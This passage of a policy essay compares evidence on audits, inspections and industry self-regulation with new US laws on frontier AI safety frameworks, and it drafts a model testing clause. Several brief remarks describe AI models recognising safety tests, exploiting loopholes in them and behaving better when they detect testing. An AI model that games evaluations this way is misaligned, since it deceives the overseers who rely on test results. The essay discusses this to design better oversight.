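Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The reform made such false readings 80% less likely. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group. Better recruits therefore cannot explain the result, because the same people were responding to different incentives.

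Six months after the last audit, average pollution in the reformed group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over, so accurate reports mattered most to the worst polluters.

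Because the researchers introduced most of the reform as one package, they could not say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for a good part of the difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

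Gujarat had already tried the usual remedies for compromised auditors, and certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off had all failed. A legislature that makes AI developers hire auditors should expect the same pressure that the METR employee described to California's senators, even if every auditor is well qualified. Repeating a sample of the work is probably the easiest part of the reform to copy. For the two-hour test, a second team could have spent a week with the same model and compared its findings with the first team's.

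### Promises without inspectors

The chemical industry's own safety programme, Responsible Care, resembles the framework duties in the AI laws. According to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006), it requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers, but does not prescribe any particular technology or level of safety.

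King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic releases from American chemical plants inside and outside the industry's Responsible Care programme between 1987 and 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the trade association did not punish members that ignored the programme's code, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. However, companies chose whether to join, and those with poor records had more reason to want the programme's good name. The study could adjust only for differences that appeared in its data, so the slower improvement may partly reflect which companies joined.

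Reducing releases was also only one of the programme's aims. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than half, while a companion study by the same researchers found that membership increased toxic pollution. These results could both be right, because a company gains directly from avoiding an explosion at its own plant, but much of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people. If this explanation is correct, a developer would follow its framework most faithfully on risks to its own business, such as the theft of model weights, and least faithfully on risks to other people.

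Programmes with no reward or penalty have a poor record. In the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% and later by 50%. Releases fell, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that joining the programme was not associated with the decline, so some of it would evidently have happened anyway.

Comparing volunteers with everyone else can also mislead. The federal workplace agency runs a voluntary scheme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but Levine pointed out that firms must have a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by chance, and only those can join, so comparing members with the industry average will make the method appear to work.

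Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves and report their own violations to the EPA. Facilities were more likely to keep this commitment if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of violations were less likely to keep it. The facilities volunteered, so some may have been more conscientious in ways not recorded in the data.

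SB 53 nearly reverses those conditions, since it sets penalties for developers but gives the state few ways to monitor them. The comparison is imperfect because the large developers wrote frameworks before any law required them to. Still, it suggests that a legislature would gain more from improving monitoring than from raising the maximum fine.

### How judges came to trust procedures

Even a regulator with good evidence may have to persuade a judge who gives too much weight to paperwork. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges treated employers' grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and similar measures in a sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges merely mentioned a measure, treated it as relevant, or inferred from its existence that the employer had complied, without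 asking whether it worked.

The last of these, which the researchers call deference, became more common over the period. Judges deferred most when the employee had little power and when the legal claim depended on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The second condition fits AI cases unusually well. A court that cannot tell whether a model is safe may be tempted to rely on how long and detailed the safety framework is.

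The study measured what judges wrote, not whether their rulings were right. Some employers with good procedures had presumably not discriminated, and the researchers could not retry the cases. Disputes that settled early left no opinion to read. The findings are therefore good evidence that judges became more willing to accept procedures at face value, but they do not show how many claimants lost cases they should have won.

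### What researchers know about AI frameworks

Research on frontier AI has so far mostly examined what developers promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

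A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Low scores are therefore only partly a sign of immature science, since each developer could reach 54% by copying its rivals. The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without solving any technical problem. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them.

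Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, and that some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear reason. They concluded that the documents suit internal use better than enforcement by outsiders.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it, so a developer with modest promises and excellent engineers would score badly. Scoring also requires judgment, and one of the researchers had helped write the risk-management model that the criteria are based on.

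The study is most useful as a baseline because it came out just before SB 53 made frameworks binding on large developers. If somebody repeats the scoring in 2027 and finds fewer specific commitments, that would support the worry that companies promise less once their promises are enforceable. Higher scores would suggest that publicity and competition matter more.

No comparable evidence exists on whether frameworks prevent harm, and the new laws are too recent to have produced any. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but they also warn that safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls risk-management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". A study of compliance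 in 2026 can compare a developer's documents with its published conduct, as the Midas Project did, but cannot yet measure an effect on catastrophes.

### What the successful programmes had in common

The table sets the measured result of each programme beside the checks and penalties that came with it.

| Programme | Who checked the firm's work | What a failing firm risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
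| State planning laws | Plants reported their own releases | A breach of the planning duty | Larger reductions, which faded |
| Random inspections in California | Government inspectors | Citations and fines | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Gujarat audits, old system | An auditor the plant had hired | Little, because the regulator distrusted the reports | 29% of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat audits, reformed | A randomly assigned auditor, with 20% of readings repeated | Closure or loss of power for the worst polluters | False readings 80% less likely, and less pollution |
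| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly nobody outside the industry | No formal sanction | Slower improvement in releases than non-members |

Required processes tended to work when someone independent could measure what the firm had done and a bad result had consequences. Neither condition was enough alone. Gujarat's regulator could always impose severe penalties, but without believable readings it could not tell which plants to penalize. Even believable readings changed little at plants that were only slightly over the limit and had little to fear.

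The planning laws are a partial exception, because plants improved for some years even though outside checks were weak. The earlier theory about planning duties can explain this if planning helped plants find changes that saved money, such as buying less solvent. A framework will also help a developer find some cheap improvements, and process duties may be worth having for those alone. The studies give much less reason to expect that a plan will make a company delay a profitable release.

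Researchers are also more likely to study programmes that keep good data, and good data are a sign of a capable regulator, so the average required process probably does worse than the ones in the table.

### Why injuries are a weak guide to catastrophes

All these studies rely on harms that happen often. The federal lottery covered 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces and could still barely detect a 3% reduction in injuries. Suppose, hypothetically, that each AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and that a process duty halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about 4,700 years of records from developers under the duty and as many from developers without it. With five developers in each group, the study would take more than 900 years.

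Counting smaller incidents instead can mislead, because small accidents may have different causes from large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were under control. Those rates mostly reflected slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid. A developer could similarly reduce its models' everyday errors every year without learning whether any of the models would help to build a weapon.

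Workplace inspectors know what to look for. Engineers understand why an unguarded saw injures people, and an employer can fit a guard the same week. An AI inspector, however, might find a danger that the developer can remove only by withholding the model.

The financial incentives also differ. Levine estimated that each random inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years by preventing costly injuries. Even employers who resented the inspection gained from it on average. A developer that delays a release can expect no comparable saving.

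Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's behaviour. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, which is one reason the repeat visits were unannounced. Unannounced tests by outside auditors are less useful if the model itself can detect that it is being tested.

The Gujarat experiment still applies better to AI than the injury studies do, because its first result was about whether reports were true, which a regulator can check without waiting for a disaster. If 29% of a developer's reported test results were false, as in Gujarat, a regulator that repeated ten randomly chosen tests would find at least one false result about 97% of the time (1 − 0.71^10). If only 1% were false, it would have to repeat about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the regulator would need to decide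 in advance how large a difference counts as a false report. Repeating the tests would also miss any danger that the original tests could not detect, even if the developer had reported every result accurately.

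## Clauses that tie process to substance

A regulator can repeat a sample of a developer's tests only if the law has required the developer to run tests and record how it ran them. The shortest clause that might do this is "A developer shall conduct and document pre-release testing." The developer in the two-hour test has probably complied with it, at least before a textualist judge, because its staff tested the model and filed a report. A drafter can tighten the clause in stages, but each addition brings a new expense or a new way to evade the law.

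### What the test covers and who runs it

The drafter can start by specifying what "testing" includes. The developer must test for each danger in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The clause should also include the earlier requirement of two testers with three years' experience, and the testers must have at least the access and tools that users will have.

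In the case of the two-hour test, the personnel files would again prove a breach, even if the developer's framework never promised expert testing. The test report would show whether the staff left a danger untested.

California considered a more detailed duty in 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version of SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. It would also have required them to report how much time and access they gave outside testers before a release. The final law is much more general on both points.

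Experienced testers are scarce, so this requirement favours developers that can outbid others for them. It also excludes talented newcomers. And it leaves a loophole, because a developer could comply by having two experts spend only two hours on the model.

### Tests "reasonably designed" to find something

A minimum number of hours would close that loophole but soon go out of date. The drafter can instead require testing that is "reasonably designed to detect" each listed danger, and require the developer to carry it out as designed.

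American financial regulators already use this standard for software. Under a 2010 rule, brokers with direct access to stock exchanges must have controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of that access. In August 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a trading firm, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. While processing 212 customer orders, the firm's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check such installations. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. Because the case was about the controls, the commission did not have to prove that anybody at Knight had foreseen the failure.

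Whether an AI test is adequate depends partly on how many attempts the testers make. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives dangerous help in 1 of every 200 attempts. Testers who make 60 attempts in two hours have about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.995^60). With 600 attempts, the chance is about 95%. The clause can require the developer to write down in advance the lowest rate of dangerous behaviour that its test would probably reveal. A court could then find that the two-hour test was badly designed, even if experts had run it, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

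The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model does not behave better when a task looks like a test. A poor test can therefore still produce a good figure, though a bad figure is strong evidence that the test was poor.

This stage brings expert witnesses back into the case, and a developer can't be sure in advance that a court will accept its design. The statute itself also has to list the dangers, because developers who could choose which risks to state would choose the ones that are easy to test for.

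### Records made at the time

The drafter can require an automatic log of every attempt and result, kept by a system that the testers cannot alter. The timestamps on the model's answers would show if a developer had padded two hours of testing to 80 hours, so the regulator would not have to rely on a witness.

The developer should also have to record its decisions. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a developer to publish its reasons for any release that posed a catastrophic risk, and the limitations of the assessments behind that decision. A milder rule would require a named officer to write down, before release, every danger the tests found and why the company is going ahead. That would not stop a reckless release, but it would make it very hard for the company to claim later that nobody knew about the dangers.

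Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, developers must keep each audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. The same period suits test logs, because a model may cause harm late in its deployment. However, if anyone can download a model's weights, its deployment may never end, so the drafter should set a fixed period for those models.

Storing logs costs little, but securing them is expensive because a log of successful attempts to get weapons instructions is itself dangerous. Engineers may also prefer to talk by phone if they know that a regulator may read their notes, and a developer could lose the log.

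### Purpose clauses and sham steps

A purpose clause has little force in a statute's opening findings. It works better inside a definition, which a textualist judge has to apply just as a purposive judge does. For example, a statute could define "testing" as "work that could reveal, before release, whether a model poses a listed danger."

The drafter can also exclude sham steps, but the obvious wording, "steps taken only to appear compliant", would require the state to prove a motive. The word "only" would also let a developer escape the exclusion by showing any other aim, such as checking the model's speed at the same time.

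Britain's general anti-abuse rule for tax, in the Finance Act 2013, mostly avoids both. A court asks whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of an arrangement's main purposes, and whether the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". An AI clause could use a similar objective test: "A step does not count towards compliance if no competent developer could reasonably have expected it to help detect a listed danger."

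This catches a developer whose experts spend 80 hours asking the model harmless questions or test a weaker version than the one it releases. The log would supply most of the evidence. The regulator could also compare the safety test with the tests the company runs to find out whether a product will sell.

Such a clause is vague, so a developer fined under it would argue that it had no fair notice. The phrase "no competent developer" reduces that problem by limiting the clause to extreme cases, but the clause then misses tests that are merely poor. The British tax authority must also ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the anti-abuse rule, and courts must take that opinion into account. An AI regulator could consult a similar panel.

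### When the records are missing

A developer that has lost its log could defeat most of these provisions unless the statute attaches a consequence to the loss. The ordinary rules of evidence may not help much, because since 2015 a US federal court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from the other side. To get that presumption, a regulator would have to prove the developer's intent, which the log was meant to make unnecessary.

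Employment law has a better model. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages from an employer that had not kept accurate records of their hours. The US Supreme Court held that they needed only enough evidence to support a reasonable inference about the work they had done. The employer then had to produce precise evidence of that work or show that the inference was wrong. Otherwise, it would have gained from breaking its duty to keep records.

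An AI statute could go further and require courts to presume that a step did not take place if the developer can't produce the required record of it, unless the developer proves otherwise. If the log of the two-hour test had disappeared, the state would need to show only that the law required a log. The developer could still call the testers as witnesses.

Presuming that a developer ran no test when the log is missing is harsh on an honest developer whose storage fails. It can also be too lenient, because a developer whose log shows that the model helped testers design a weapon may prefer that presumption to producing the log. The clause should therefore let the court draw a worse inference when the developer destroyed the log deliberately. This brings back the question of intent, but only in the cases where it matters most.

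### False reports and later lawsuits

For false reports, the drafter could set one fault element for facts and another for judgments. A log can settle who tested a model and for how long, so a developer should be liable for a material error about either, regardless of fault, unless it corrects the error promptly. A statement that the risk is low is a judgment, and the developer could defend it by proving that the judgment was honest and reasonable. The developer would therefore be liable for falsely announcing that it had "completed pre-release testing", whether a press officer or a manager wrote the words. Lawyers would respond by rephrasing facts as beliefs, such as "we believe our testing was thorough", but the developer would then have to prove its grounds for the belief.

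The drafter must also decide how compliance or breach affects other lawsuits, such as a negligence claim by victims of an attack in which somebody used the model. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue over a violation but preserves rights under other laws, which leaves open whether a court may treat a violation as evidence of negligence.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. A California drafter who doesn't address whether the presumption applies may therefore give victims the benefit of it without the Legislature ever having discussed it.

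Under the simplest fair rule, compliance and breach are both relevant evidence, but neither is conclusive. The developer could show the jury its test report, and the victims could show that the testers had no training. The drawback is that every record a developer keeps for the regulator may become evidence for somebody suing it.

### Deemed compliance with a code or standard

Developers will want a more certain standard than "reasonably designed". A legislature can provide one by deeming developers compliant if they follow a named code or standard for testing. California already allows deemed compliance for incident reporting. If the rule is conclusive, a regulator loses even when it can prove that the code missed an obvious danger. A rebuttable rule still gives the developer an advantage in court, but the regulator can overcome it with evidence.

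The EU's Code of Practice has a weaker effect than either. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. But under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A harmonised standard will have more force, because the Act presumes that a provider following one has complied with a duty as far as the standard covers it.

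California considered a stronger clause in SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, though the claimant could have rebutted that presumption.

The final act, signed on 9 September 2026, has no such presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit was performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit alleging harm. Read literally, this makes the audit relevant even if the developer did badly in it, though a court will presumably want to see the findings. The provision covers only cases about harm, so it would not help a developer that the Attorney General sued for breaking its framework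 without hurting anyone.

A drafter who wants a rebuttable presumption should specify how much evidence rebuts it. California law has two kinds. One disappears as soon as the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding, so the log of the two-hour test would remove it. The other stays until the other side proves the opposite. If a statute just says "rebuttable", a court has to decide which kind the Legislature meant.

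Other limits matter as much as the burden of proof:

- The developer must actually follow the standard, and a certificate is not enough. In Illinois, a developer that opts for an approved federal standard is deemed compliant only "to the extent" that it meets it.
- The presumption covers only the dangers that the standard addresses.
- It expires after a fixed period, such as two years, unless the regulator renews it.
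- It does not protect a developer that knew of a danger the standard had missed. The officer's record from before the release would be the best evidence of what the company knew.

### What auditors check, and who pays them

Auditors could find a breach before the regulator has any reason to suspect one. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its framework would approve a useless test that the framework allowed. Checking whether the framework is adequate would expose that test, but it requires judgments on questions that the science often can't settle.

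Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audits a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework duties. That section also bans misleading statements, so an auditor checking the two-hour test would have to compare the framework with the log, and the announcement with both. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but does not have to decide whether the promised tests were any good.

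The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, a problem that certification and rotation failed to solve in Gujarat. The developer may also forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, and redact the report before sending it to the state.

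California's AB 1405, signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described an earlier version as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may assess the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must report whether the company "implemented and adhered to" its own safety protocols, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose what they couldn't examine. They must also keep the documents behind their findings for ten years, which could be difficult if the same audit is also used in Illinois and the developer has banned copying.

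Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. The Legislature dropped a proposed ban on taking such a job within 12 months after the audit.

SB 813 comes closest to checking adequacy. By January 2028, the state must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An earlier version also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. The final act does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary. An assessed company may pay market rates, but the payment terms cannot depend on the result.

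President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as voluntary and notes that bills in Congress to require independent audits have not become law. Since nobody can enforce the accord, a company could in practice decide what its auditor examines. But a company that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk could be liable under the state laws on misleading statements.

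| | Must the auditor check that the developer followed its framework? | Must the auditor judge whether the framework is adequate? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, though the auditor assesses internal controls | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, if it is within the scope of an audit | No, though the auditor may suggest remedies | Usually the audited company |
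| California SB 813 | No | No, but designated organisations should be able to | Usually the assessed company |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Presumably the company |

Business groups object that auditing is premature. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 partly because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. This is a serious objection to audits that judge whether safety measures are adequate, but a much weaker one to audits that check a developer's promises against its logs. A sensible law would begin with annual checks on whether developers kept their promises, and have auditors repeat a few of the tests as a limited check on quality.

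Repeating tests on a frontier model is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. To avoid this kind of dependence on developers, Illinois could pay auditors through the fee it already charges large developers to cover the cost of running its act. The Legislature would also have to let the state choose the auditor.

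### The full clause

The following clause is an illustration. It combines the stages and leaves the size of the penalty to the rest of the statute.

> (a) Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer shall test it for each danger listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. "Testing" means work that could reveal such a danger before release. (b) The testing must be reasonably designed to detect each listed danger, and the developer shall carry it out as designed. At least two testers must have three years' experience in adversarial testing. All testers must have at least the access and tools that users will have. (c) Before testing, the developer shall record its plan and the lowest rate of dangerous behaviour that the plan would probably reveal. During testing, a system that the testers cannot alter shall log every attempt and result. Before release, a named officer shall record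 each danger found and the reasons for the release. (d) The developer shall keep these records while it offers the model and for five years afterwards, or for ten years from release if it has published the model's weights. (e) A step does not count towards compliance if no competent developer could reasonably have expected it to help detect a listed danger. (f) If the developer cannot produce a required record, the court shall presume that the step did not take place unless the developer proves otherwise. If the developer deliberately destroyed the record, the court may draw any inference less favourable to the developer that the evidence supports. (g) The developer shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about its testing. It has a defence if it proves that the statement was an honest and reasonable judgment, or that it publicly corrected an error of fact within 14 days.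 (h) If the developer followed a standard that the regulator approved within the past two years, the court shall presume that its testing was reasonably designed to detect the dangers the standard covers. The state may rebut this by proving otherwise. The presumption does not apply to a danger that the developer knew the standard had missed. (i) Each year, an auditor chosen by the regulator and paid from developers' fees shall check compliance with this section and repeat a sample of the tests. (j) In any other proceeding, compliance with or breach of this section is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

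People who want the law to regulate only process will object most to the words "reasonably designed". A developer could spend a month on testing it believed was sound, and a judge could rule three years later that it was not. To avoid that risk, most developers would follow whatever standard the regulator had approved, even when their own engineers knew a better method. The approved standard would then become the rule in practice, and it could go out of date as quickly as the prescriptive rules that AEI warns against.

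A supporter of a substantive standard would see paragraph (c) as the weak point. An officer could write that the model will help any user make a nerve agent, add that a competitor is about to release a similar model, and approve the release. The developer would still have complied with every paragraph. Victims could use the record in court under (j), but only after an attack.

The clause treats deliberate breaches much like honest mistakes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the law to punish dishonesty. A manager who knowingly picks untrained testers to meet a launch date commits the same breach as one who thought they were qualified, and the company faces the same maximum penalty. If a month's delay would cost more than the fine, the company can choose to break the rule and pay. The legislature could set a much higher penalty for knowing breaches, but to impose it the state would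 need evidence of what the manager knew, such as emails.
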